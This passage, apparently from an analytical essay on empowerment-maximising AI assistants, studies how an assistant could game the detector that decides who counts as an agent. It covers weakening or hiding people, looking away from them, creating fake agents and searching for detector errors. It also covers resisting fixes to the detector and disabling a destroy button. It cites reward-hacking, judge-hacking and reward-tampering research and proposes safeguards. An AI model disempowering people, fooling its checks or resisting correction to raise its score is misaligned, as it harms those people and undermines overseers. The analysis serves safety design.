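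Confusion can have the same effect as ignorance when the detector measures goal-directedness. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a visitor who picks the right one of two doors 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as the mouse. If the assistant moves her meeting so often that she is right only 65% of the time, her score falls to 0.05, and a detector with a cut-off of 0.1 would stop counting her as an agent.

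Kenton and colleagues discuss a practical parallel, in which a recommender gains by changing its users. Critics worry that content recommenders push users towards extreme views, because people with such views are more predictable and it is easier to find things they will click on. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that this may not remove the incentive. If engineers fit the model to past users' behaviour, its predictions depend on how people change after seeing recommendations, and the recommender can still learn to exploit those changes. This argument is based on causal diagrams, not on measurements of a recommender, but it shows that scoring a system on a model's predictions about people doesn't necessarily stop it from gaining by influencing them.

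A Markov blanket test tends to merge things that move together, so the assistant can change what counts as a separate entity by changing how people move. For example, it could send all twenty lawyers the same reminder at the same minute and hold the lifts until everyone had arrived. If the power estimate covers everything the lawyers could do independently, P gains as much as it does when the firm replaces them on the list. If the estimate covers only what they actually do, the synchronised group's power is 1 bit, but P still rises from −3.3 to 1. An assistant that maximises the sum would have no reason to merge the lawyers. It might instead stagger the movements of people who share a switch, so that the detector kept counting the switch once for each person.

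Objects can also pass a test. A program of a few lines could track which of two actions has recently succeeded more often and choose that one. In the mouse's place, it would change sides when the cheese moved, so it would pass the causal test. The assistant would have to leave the program's learning switched on, since a frozen copy would fail, but that would take almost no resources. If each program controlled a lamp with four colours, it would have 2 bits of empowerment, and adding it would raise the sum by as much as giving C 2 bits. A thousand such programs would add 2,000 bits.

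Adding a single powerful program raises the mean more than adding many weak ones. A program with 1,024 reliable settings has 10 bits of empowerment, and adding it to A, B and C would raise the mean from 1.67 to 3.75 bits. Under P, any extra entry lowers the score, so an assistant would have no reason to build such programs.

### Looking away

An assistant can also change what it observes without changing anyone. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions this among the limitations of its method, which assumes that the human and the assistant share the same state space. The paper warns that an assistant that can restrict the information in its own observations might hack its reward, scoring well without helping.

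The paper gives no example, but its formula suggests one. Effective empowerment measures how much information a person's action gives about the future beyond what the current state gives. Suppose a woman always goes to the meeting room in the morning and to the canteen at noon. If the assistant reads the clock, it can predict where she will go, so her action adds no information and her effective empowerment is 0 bits. If it stops reading the clock, she seems to choose freely between the two rooms, and her effective empowerment rises to 1 bit even though she can do no more than before.

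Looking away affects membership even more simply, because a detector can't recognise someone who never appears in its input. If the assistant saves electricity by switching off the corridor lights just before the cleaner arrives, the cameras may miss her, and P will be higher than if she were on the list. An assistant that maximises the sum would instead light the corridor and point its cameras at anything the detector might count.

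How much the assistant gains depends on how the system treats people it can't currently see. If it drops them from the list of agents, any blind spot can shorten that list. If it remembers them and keeps its last estimate of their power, losing sight of the cleaner no longer removes her. But the assistant would still gain by never recording her. It could also observe people when they have the most options and look away while they lose options.

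### Searching for the detector's mistakes

The assistant can exploit a detector's weaknesses without understanding them. If it tries many actions and repeats those with the highest scores, it will also repeat actions that happen to cause favourable errors. Suppose a detector errs in the assistant's favour in one situation out of 1,000, independently each time. An assistant that compares 1,000 situations has a 63% chance of finding at least one such error, and with 5,000 situations the chance is over 99%. The detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy in the situations that the assistant selects.

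*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) shows how far such a search can go. A reward model is a trained model that rates answers, and developers often use its scores to train language models. In the experiment, a language model wrote answers, and a fixed scrambling rule turned them into nonsense by replacing each piece of text with another. At first, only 1.125% of the nonsense answers scored higher than reference answers from GPT-5. The researchers then trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's score. By the end, all of the nonsense answers beat the reference answers, and their average score had risen from −18.15 to 43.78, compared with 17.48 for the reference answers. Because the scrambling rule stayed the same, the improvement came from the language model learning which nonsense the reward model scored highly.

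*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to favour answers containing apologies. The language model in training exploited this preference until training collapsed. The paper proposes letting the reward model adapt as the language model changes, so that the language model can't keep exploiting one fixed pattern. In an empowerment objective, however, a detector that adapts to the assistant's behaviour gives the assistant a way to influence the detector's parameters.

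Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit language models that grade mathematics without having seen graded examples. A judge of agency might be harder to protect, because questions in mathematics usually have definite answers, while the question of whether a guide dog or a law firm is an agent does not.

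Researchers usually measure this kind of failure with a second scorer. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained a model against one reward model and also scored its answers with a separate reference model. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the apparent improvement comes from quirks of the first scorer. For an agent detector, the corresponding gap would be between the list of agents used to compute the assistant's score and a list from a detector the assistant never trained against.

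Image classifiers are closer to a detector that has to find people on camera. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes results for models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist deliberately altered images. Eleven of them classified 70% to 79% of ordinary photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that here changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, their accuracy fell to between 39% and 54%. Two models with almost equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, 75.3% and 75.0%, scored 38.8% and 53.6% under attack, a difference that testing only on ordinary photographs would not have revealed.

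These figures don't directly predict how often a detector would miss people. The classifiers had to choose among a thousand categories, and many of their mistakes might not matter to a detector that only has to recognise people. The attacks also altered individual pixels, mostly with access to the classifier's internal calculations, while an assistant that can only move lifts and dim lights has much coarser control. But physical objects can cause such errors too. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences for person detectors in the physical world.

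Giving a detector more time to reason doesn't reliably make it more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied a setup in which one model describes an attacked image and the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons from the description. When the description was badly wrong, the reasoning led to a wrong label. Extra computation could add robustness when the model describing the image was already fairly robust. A detector that reasons at length about who is an agent would likewise depend on its first description.

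Optimising against a learned judge sometimes works, however. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model with a judge that compared pairs of answers. The judge saw each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second answer, and did not see the model's reasoning. The training also discouraged repetition, and the developers used the model from step 20 to limit drift. On independent benchmarks, it gained 13.2 points in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 8.8 in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. These are selected gains, and the paper also reports regressions. Still, they suggest that a brief search with safeguards can bring real improvements before it finds many of the judge's errors, though an assistant that ran a building for years would search for much longer.

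None of these experiments involved an agent detector or an empowerment objective. They make it likely that strong optimisation would find errors in a learned detector, but they don't show how often those errors would concern people, or whether an assistant could cause them with the actions it has.

### When helping is the cheaper way to score

One might object that an assistant would rarely bother with any of this. Synchronising twenty lawyers or confusing a visitor every day takes effort, and somebody would probably notice, whereas opening a door is easy. The objection is sound whenever

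gain from helping − cost of helping > gain from a changed list − cost of changing it − expected loss if people find out

with everything measured in units of the score. In the threshold example, an extra bit for the receptionist adds 0.45 to P and dropping her adds 1.11. The assistant would therefore help her only if dropping her cost at least 0.66 more, counting the risk of discovery. If both were free, it would drop her.

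Several conditions favour helping people over changing who is on the list. Under the sum, the assistant never gains by dropping someone who has power, so if it also can't easily create new entries, it has little to gain from changing the list. If the detector recognises people with a wide margin, pushing them off the list is hard. Helping may also need less upkeep, since a repaired lift keeps working, while the assistant may have to hide a person again every day.

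Cannell points out that people exercise much of their control over the future through other agents, so weakening the receptionist may also weaken A and B. Under P, even that may not deter the assistant. If A and B each lost one bit when she dropped off the list, P would be 0.42, still above the original 0.30. If B lost slightly more than one bit, he would fall below the threshold too, and P would rise to 2.

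The risk of discovery deters the assistant only if discovery would lower its score. People might pause or dismantle an assistant they caught hiding someone. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable buttons for pausing and destroying it. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves the pause button enabled unless people are too likely to use either button or its help is too valuable to interrupt. It allows a pause partly because the button gives people an additional power, but it considers only the power of the people it counts.

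The objection also assumes that changing the list takes effort, but some of the most effective ways to change it require the assistant to do nothing. It can fail to post a notice about the lift, put off a repair that would keep the receptionist above 1 bit, or leave a corridor dark. These omissions save effort and look like ordinary thrift or neglect. The assistant also won't necessarily help just because it can. In the gridworlds of Yang and colleagues, it disempowered the uncounted bystander even when it could have taken actions that benefited both people.

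## When the AI's picture of the world changes

A frozen detector can stop working even if the people in the building stay the same and every camera stays on. The detector takes the assistant's world model as input, and an assistant that runs a building for years will probably replace that model with a better one. A detector that counts bodies will find nobody if the new model contains only heat sources and air currents.

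An objective is *ontology-dependent* if its terms refer to things in a particular world model. When the AI replaces that model, the objective becomes undefined if its terms no longer refer to anything, and changes meaning if they now refer to something else. An undefined objective may produce an error that an engineer notices. But a program might instead treat "no bodies found" as an empty list, and the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's rule gives an empty list the highest possible reward.

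### Translating a goal into a new model

Replacing the model in this way causes what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. In de Blanc's example, an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

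If an agent's goal concerns only its own inputs, the goal still makes sense when the agent changes its model of the world, because the inputs stay the same. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has this kind of goal: it maximises the rewards it receives as input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. An assistant that empowers others faces a further obstacle, because its goal would have to concern other people's inputs and actions, which it can't identify without first finding those people in its model.

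De Blanc instead translates the goal. He considers models with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with some probability and produces an observation that depends on that state. A table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. The possible actions and observations are the same in both.

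A mapping φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. If the old goal gives each old state o a utility U(o), then the utility of a new state s is the average

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend on how the states behave and not on their names, and to match states almost one to one if the two models are almost the same. He therefore adds a second mapping in the opposite direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse, and looks for a pair of mappings that lets each model simulate the other. For example, the agent could predict the result of an action by translating its present state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. That prediction should be close to the new model's own. The best pair minimises

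Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over the agent's actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first.

De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. De Blanc's program began with random mappings and repeatedly made small changes that reduced the total divergence. Different starting points led to different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. That solution maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old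 third. It splits the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. Only the right end gets a utility of 1, so the agent still goes there, as most people would expect.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find something better. It takes too much computation for large models, and it doesn't yet cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors change. It was easy to see that the method worked in the corridor example because that problem has an obvious right answer. There may be no such answer when the AI has to translate a list of people.

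### From squares to people

To apply this method to empowerment, engineers could use the score of each old state as its utility. The AI would then never have to run the detector on the new model, so a failure to detect bodies there couldn't leave it with an empty list. But the translated score would keep every omission in the old score. If the old model left out the cleaner, what happens to her can't affect the score, even if the new model represents her clearly.

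The mapping from the old model to the new one has more or less to determine depending on what the new model contains. If the new model describes cells, the mapping must determine which groups of cells make up one person. If it describes households, it may not include who makes the decisions in each one, and the mapping can't recover that information. If it describes computations, the receptionist and the room-booking program may belong to the same category, and a program that runs on two machines may count as one computation or two.

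Accurate prediction doesn't settle these questions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal variables. Suppose an office on the third floor has a heating dial with four settings. The assistant's new model records only the dial's position and predicts it accurately. One mapping translates these records into an old state with one person in the office, who turns the dial, and another into an old state with two people, either of whom can turn it. Both give the right predictions for the dial. The table shows the score under each mapping if the only other person in the building is A, who has 3 bits. As before, ξ is 1, and each person's power is what she could do if the other left the dial alone.

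| People in the office | Sum | Mean | Minimum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Two | 7 | 2.33 | 2 | 0.68 |

An assistant that could choose the mapping would choose the one with two people under the sum and the one with one person under the mean or P. Under the minimum, it would have no preference between them. A third mapping, which attributes the dial to an automatic timer, predicts the readings equally well and leaves only A on the list. It scores 3 under every rule, which is the highest score of the three mappings under the mean, the minimum and P.

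De Blanc's formula settles the choice between one and two people, because it also requires the new model to simulate the old one. A mapping that always assumed one person could never reproduce the old states with two, so its divergence would be infinite. The divergence is smallest when φ gives each possibility a probability of one half, which gives a P of 1.05. At least the assistant didn't pick this compromise for its own benefit. But the half depends on how finely the old model's designers happened to divide the possibilities, not on evidence about the office. If the old model had also recorded whether two people sharing an office were friends, with no effect on the dial, it would have two versions of the state with two people, and the probability of two people would rise to two thirds. De Blanc doesn't discuss such a case, and these figures come from applying his formula to it.

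### Convenient world models

If the score can influence which model the AI adopts, the AI may come to use whichever model gives the highest score. Heitzig and Potham raised this danger in 2025, when they called for independent attempts to break their approach and suggested that faults in training the world model could make it "convenient" but inaccurate. In 2026, they added that such models could also result from choosing how detailed the model should be and which goals people might have.

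Unrepresentative data could cause a fault in training. If the model learned how people move by training on records of staff who know the building, it might predict that every visitor can find the exit. The assistant would then rate the visitors' power as high, and its objective would give it no reason to put up signs.

The level of detail in the AI's model can change the score even if the list of people stays the same. Suppose a woman can go into either of two rooms. If each room is one possible goal, she has 1 bit of power. A more detailed model treats each of four spots in each room as a goal, though what she can do hasn't changed. If she can choose the spot, she has eight goals and 3 bits. If she always ends up in a random spot in the room she picks, she reaches any given spot with a probability of at most one quarter, and with ζ = 2 and no discounting her power is log₂(8 × 1/16) = −1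 bit. An AI that could set the level of detail could therefore raise the score by describing the world finely where people have control and coarsely where they don't.

Heitzig and Potham recognise a similar problem with goals. A list with many variants of one goal and few of another distorts the measure, and somebody could use such a list to manipulate it. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, they suggest treating every state of the world model as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But in 2025 they had advised against goals that consist of a single state, partly because such goals would behave badly when the model became more detailed. The eight spots are an example of this problem. If every state is a goal, the choice of states can distort the measure just as the choice of goals could.

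Engineers could reject a convenient model if its predictions turned out wrong. That would catch the model that overestimates visitors, once enough of them got lost. It wouldn't help with the heating dial, where the convenient model is as accurate as any other, or with predictions that make themselves come true. Heitzig and Potham mention this second difficulty for any world model that guides decisions. If the model predicts that nobody will come in on Sunday, the assistant keeps the doors locked, so nobody comes in.

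### Will capable models share the concept of an agent?

These problems would matter less if every capable model developed much the same concept of an agent. Engineers could then find that concept in each new model and connect the objective to it. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell expects something close to this. He describes agency as "relatively easy to recognize" and cites Kenton and colleagues' causal definition as support, which he thinks is closely connected to empowerment.

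His essay also gives a reason to expect such a concept in any powerful AI. To predict a world with people in it, the AI will need models of itself and of others. A mind learns most of what it knows about minds from itself, so the AI can use its self-model as a template for others until it has enough evidence to model a particular individual separately. Chess players do this when they predict an opponent's move by asking what they themselves would play. Cannell notes that the same habit leads people to overestimate how much others think as they do. An AI's template would presumably fit worst for those least like the AI, such as an infant or a guide dog.

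In his comment under the essay, Byrnes doubts that learned concepts extend this far. He cannot say how he would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He expects an AI to learn its concept of empowerment, "like all concepts", from associations and examples. The examples would show people empowering other people in everyday life, and would give the AI no clear way to apply the concept to a strange future and no motive to develop one. He proposes that people devise a formula themselves, give it a new name, and train the AI on many worked examples.

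Cannell replied that he wasn't relying on a learned concept, because empowerment would be the AI's built-in utility function. That answers Byrnes on how to calculate empowerment, but the formula still requires identifying whose actions to use, which Cannell leaves to a recognition model. Byrnes's objection therefore applies to the concept of "agent" even if a formula replaces the learned concept of empowerment. The two views are compatible for adults who walk and talk, because almost any useful model of an office building would have to represent them. They conflict over unusual cases, where Cannell's argument shows that an AI needs some way to predict the entity, but not that it will sort entities into agents and non-agents as people would.

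Wentworth and Lorell give a mathematical condition under which one model must contain a concept from another. Suppose two models make the same predictions about two sets of observations, such as the building's morning and afternoon records. Suppose also that the second model's hidden variables explain everything that connects the two sets, so once you know those variables, the morning records don't help you predict the afternoon ones. If you can work out a concept in the first model from either set alone, then the second model's hidden variables must determine it. Roughly, both sets contain the information about the concept, so that information must be part of what connects them.

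A *natural latent* is a hidden variable that explains the connection between two sets of observations and can be worked out from either set alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, since you can measure it in any sizeable part of the container, and distant parts are nearly independent once you know it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a model's explanatory variable is certain to translate into every other such model only if it is a natural latent. Another model might use one set of observations as its hidden variable, so a concept that those observations don't reveal could be missing from it.

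The result also holds approximately. In their worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first batch. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

The number of people in the third-floor office fails the test, because it can't be worked out from either the morning's or the afternoon's dial readings. If the assistant also recorded voices, and both people spoke every morning and every afternoon, either record alone would show that there were two people. Any model that predicted those records and explained their connection would then have to contain that information. The guarantee is weakest for people who leave few traces, such as a one-time visitor or the woman sitting silently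 in the storeroom. Even where it holds, engineers have to find the information in the new model, and it may not be a single variable called "person".

Wentworth and Lorell agree with those who expect concepts to converge. They conclude that convergence is largely the default because babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain many concepts people can interpret, and engineers can merge parts of different networks. But the network studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024 and concern concepts in general, and their own contribution is a proof rather than an experiment. The rough map that Arghal and colleagues recovered from a language model in 2026 is more recent evidence, but they tested only one model and didn't ask it to tell agents from other things.

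*Asking without Telling* (2020), an older study, is more directly relevant to people. It examined BERT and ELMo, two early language models that turn text into numerical representations. Its method trains a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question by first sorting the inputs into categories of its own. Some of these categories corresponded closely to whether a name belonged to a person. Others, such as large as opposed to small numbers, didn't appear in the standard labels. So even early models distinguished people from other things when processing names, though this is much easier than recognising a silent person through heat sensors.

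### Finding the same person later

An AI that plans far ahead cannot avoid the unusual cases, because it has to find each person again in the states it predicts. Cannell treats continuity of identity as a consequence of this requirement. But requiring the AI to follow the same agent doesn't define what makes a later agent the same one. This problem is pressing in the future Cannell hopes for, where people may eventually leave their bodies and "split, merge, and change".

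Suppose a woman with 2 bits of power becomes ten copies with 2 bits each. If the AI counts all ten, the sum rises to 20 and P falls from 2 to −1.32. If it counts them as one person, both scores stay at 2. An AI that maximised the sum would gain by making copies, while one that maximised P would gain by preventing copies or counting them as one person. A rule that only one copy can be the original would force the AI to decide which one it is, and it might choose the most powerful copy and stop counting the rest.

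When people merge, the AI may count their successor more than once. For example, two people with 1 bit of empowerment each might become a single mind with 2 bits. If the AI searches for each person's successor separately, it finds that mind twice, and the total doubles from 2 bits to 4. If it counts the mind only once, the total stays at 2.

People change gradually even without future technology. Suppose each year leaves a person 95% similar to how she was the year before, and that these changes multiply. If the AI compares her with the previous year and requires 90% similarity, it will always recognise her. If it compares her with how she was at the start and requires 50%, it will stop recognising her in the fourteenth year, when her similarity falls to 49%. Under this second rule, a child who grew up normally would drop off the list, and P would rise when that happened. The year-by-year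 comparison avoids this, but it would also let the AI turn her into someone entirely different in small steps and credit her with that person's power.

Byrnes raises a version of this problem in the same comment. In one case, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday on she acquires more resources for herself. He doesn't see how the formula would favour the first case and reject the second. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans could create wealth for her more effectively than it could brainwash her into creating it. That may often be true, but her protection then depends on which method is more efficient. If brainwashing were more efficient and the AI still recognised her afterwards, the formula would favour it.

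A feature that stays constant can be a poor basis for identity. Wentworth and Lorell observe that if one part of a system's state almost certainly persists while the rest is scrambled, the persistent part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. Different models would then probably share it. A person's genome persists in this way, and an AI could use it to recognise her at five and at fifty. But identical twins have nearly the same genome, a mind that had left its body would have none, and brainwashing a woman would leave hers unchanged.

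## Designs that limit the incentive to redraw the list

The simplest way to stop an AI from redrawing the list is to have people write it. The engineers could enter the name of everyone who works in the building and let nobody else edit the file. Retraining would then never remove C, and P would stay at −0.46 while she sat in the storeroom.

Such a list soon goes out of date. It omits new recruits, visitors and children born after the engineers wrote it, and it can't include kinds of beings that nobody foresaw. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about what can happen to a bystander who isn't on the list. They call an assistant's action a local tradeoff if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with a reference assistant. If the assistant makes such tradeoffs often enough for the bystander's total loss to exceed any gains from its other actions, the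 bystander ends up worse off. For example, ten extra tradeoffs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits outweigh gains of 2 bits from other actions. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it doesn't assume a hostile assistant.

A written rule, such as "everyone with a badge", would cover the recruits. But if the assistant controls the badge printer, it can raise P by printing badges slowly. Even with a list of names, the assistant has to find each person before it can estimate her power. If it mistakenly estimates C's power at 10 bits, P rises to 1.41, almost as high as if it had dropped her. A fixed list keeps C in the formula but doesn't ensure that the estimate of her power is correct.

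Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse a similar choice between scoring a system by people's fixed or changing preferences. In their example, Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want it to if he came to believe them. The first one scores −100 by his initial preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time and plans more than two steps ahead does best by always showing him conspiracy theories. Scoring every step by his initial preferences removes that incentive. But if he already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him indefinitely.

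Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a serious flaw in each. Some rewarded undesirable influence, and others were so cautious that in many settings the AI could only do nothing. Their analysis doesn't cover who counts as an agent, but the analogy is close. Fixing the list on the first day makes its omissions permanent. If the AI instead scores each moment by the list in force at the time, it can raise its score by changing the list.

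### Judging every future with the present detector

A third option is to let the detector change but give the AI no credit for the change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *current-reward-function optimization* and trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary learning agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

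where S_t is the state of the world at a future time t, and Θ_t is the reward function that will be in force then. The alternative is to maximise

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

where k is the present moment. The agent imagines possible futures, including some in which its reward function has changed, and scores them all with the one it has now.

The same idea works for a detector. Suppose the assistant could let a faulty retraining run go ahead, after which the detector would no longer count C. An ordinary assistant expects a P of 1.42 from the faulty run and 0.68 from freeing C and giving her 2 bits, so it lets the run go ahead. An assistant that judges outcomes with its present detector still counts C after the faulty run. It expects −0.46 from the run and 0.68 from freeing her, so it frees her.

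This removes the reward for corrupting the detector, but may give the assistant a reason to protect a bad one. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and two squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. If an agent uses its current reward function and takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though it would always act on its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues derived these results for ideal agents from causal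 diagrams and did not train any agents.

Suppose the detector misses infants, and the engineers plan to correct this on Friday. An assistant that takes future changes into account may try to stop them, because from Friday it would spend effort on infants, which has no value under its present detector. An assistant that ignores future changes has no reason to stop them, but it also has no reason to protect the detector from an accident or a vandal. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function matters more than letting the user change it. Since the first list of agents will probably contain mistakes, ignoring future changes seems the better choice here. The learning algorithm may affect which behaviour engineers get. Work that Everitt and colleagues cite suggests that Q-learning, a standard method, tends to ignore future changes, while some versions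 of the related method SARSA take them into account.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the AI's actions. A building could easily violate this assumption. If the doors opened only for people the detector counted, changing the detector would change people's power directly, and the assistant would again have a reason to influence the detector. Everitt and colleagues leave *intrinsic objectives*, those not tied to an outside task, to future work. Empowerment is usually one of these, so applying their result to a list of agents is an extrapolation.

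### What the present detector sees

The present detector can still misjudge a future if the assistant controls the detector's input. In another gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. The agent knows that it taped up the pictures, so it doesn't believe it has more diamonds. Similarly, an assistant that switches off the corridor lights still expects the cleaner at nine, so a detector that uses the assistant's beliefs would count her.

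That works only if the assistant already knows about the cleaner and the detector interprets its beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which two models are both 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, but one encodes this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. An assistant that ignores future changes would have no reason to switch from one model to the other, but engineers might cause such a switch by installing a better world model.

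Giving the detector its own cameras can make the problem worse, because the assistant can then blind the detector without losing any information itself. When the two share cameras, darkening them also deprives the assistant of useful information.

Using the present detector doesn't prevent the assistant from changing people either. With a threshold of 1 bit, the detector would still exclude the receptionist from any future in which she has 0.9 bits, so the assistant would still gain by weakening her.

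### Evidence the AI can't influence

If the detector has to keep learning, engineers can try to separate what it learns from what the AI does. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs for this. One is *direct learning*, in which the AI treats the correct reward function as a hidden fact and people's statements only as evidence about it.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that C counts as an agent. It asks the receptionist, who says no because C never signed in. If the assistant knows that this is her reason, her answer doesn't change its estimate. It therefore gains nothing by asking her instead of the caretaker, unlike an assistant that accepts the first answer it gets.

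The protection disappears if the assistant misjudges how reliable people are. If the designers tell it that the receptionist is right 90% of the time, whatever her reasons, her answer lowers the assistant's probability that C counts as an agent to 10%. The assistant then expects an average P of 1.23 instead of 0.48 if it leaves C locked in. The designers have to supply this estimate of reliability because the assistant never observes the correct answer. They must also define what makes an answer correct, because agency depends on a frame, and until someone chooses one there is no hidden fact about whether the guide dog or the law firm counts as an agent.

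The second design is the counterfactual one from the example with two parents. It sets the AI's goal to whatever people would have told it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For instance, the assistant might predict which list people would have drawn up if it had left the doors and lights on their normal settings. The assistant can't change that list by phrasing a question cleverly. But suppose the caretaker finds C only because the assistant happens to unlock the storeroom, and then adds her to the list. The assistant may ignore this correction, because nobody would have found her under the harmless policy.

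Both designs can require a lot of computation. They also leave the AI with a reason to seek more information, which Everitt and colleagues warn could lead it to interrogate people forcefully. As a fallback, they suggest that, with either design, the AI should also ignore future changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace it with a reward function that changes only when they edit it, and the AI has no reason to resist.

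Outside approval is easier to build. The assistant proposes a change to the list, and someone accepts or rejects it. This prevents silent changes, but the assistant still decides what to propose. Under P, it would have no reason to propose the new recruit, so other people must be able to propose names too. The receptionist could be the approver because she knows the building, but the assistant deals with her every day and can learn what persuades her. A panel that never deals with the assistant is harder to influence, but slower and less well informed.

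### No silent removal

Designers can remove the incentive to drop C under P by permanently counting everyone who has ever been on the list at their actual power. If the detector stops recognising C, the sum inside the logarithm is still ⅛ + ¼ + 1, so P stays at −0.46. Giving her 2 bits still raises P to 0.68.

The rule also removes the incentive to weaken the receptionist below the detector's 1-bit threshold. If she stays in the formula, weakening her from 1.2 bits to 0.9 lowers P from 0.30 to 0.13 instead of raising it to 1.42. Neither a frozen detector nor one that judges every future from the present would have removed that incentive.

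The drawback is that the assistant must keep estimating the power of people its detector no longer recognises. If it repeats its last estimate, it can take power away from them without lowering its score. The rule also doesn't protect people the assistant has never counted. Under P, it even gives the assistant more reason to avoid detecting someone for the first time, since anyone the detector recognises once stays in the formula permanently.

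With a sum, the assistant gains by adding entries, so controls on additions matter more than controls on removals. The rule is of little use here and can do harm, because it makes every addition permanent. The 2,000 bits from a thousand small programs would stay in the score even after an engineer noticed the mistake. The designers could count only the power that an entity gains after joining. Then the lift would add nothing to the sum when it joined. But the assistant could still add each program while it had one setting and then give it four, which would raise the sum by 2 bits per program.

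Even P needs a way to remove people, or the dead would stay in the formula forever with 0 bits. But simply deleting them would reward the assistant for their deaths. One solution is to judge every future with the present list, so that C counts as having 0 bits in any future where she is dead. If she does die, people outside the system can then approve her removal. As long as the assistant ignores future changes to the list when it plans, it never counts a death as a gain.

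### Taking the worst score

Engineers who can't tell which detector is right could run several and use the lowest score. The assistant would then gain nothing by switching to a more convenient detector. Which list gives the lowest score depends on the aggregation rule. Among the four detectors in the earlier example with an infant and a room-booking program, the lowest P (0.09) comes from the widest list, which includes both, while the lowest sum (5) comes from the narrowest, which includes neither. The same pattern holds whenever the widest list contains all the others and they all contain the narrowest, because adding an entry lowers P but never lowers the sum.

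For P, this is useful protection. The assistant can't drop the infant from the list unless every detector that recognises her fails. If two detectors each missed her in 1% of situations, and their errors were independent, both would miss her in only 0.01%. But detectors with the same training data will often make the same mistakes, and an assistant that searched for shared mistakes would find them more than 0.01% of the time.

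If the objective sums the empowerment of all agents, using the lowest score from any detector stops the assistant from gaining by getting a single detector to classify the lift as an agent. But this also removes any reward for helping the infant, because the strictest detector doesn't classify her as an agent. Designers who use a sum would have to add her to the list of agents by hand.

One bad detector can also dominate the result. If it recognises nobody, the sum is 0 whatever the assistant does, so the assistant gets no reward for helping people. If it counts a thousand chairs, it produces the lowest P every time. The engineers therefore have to exclude absurd detectors first, which requires some agreement about who counts.

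### Is a wider list more robust?

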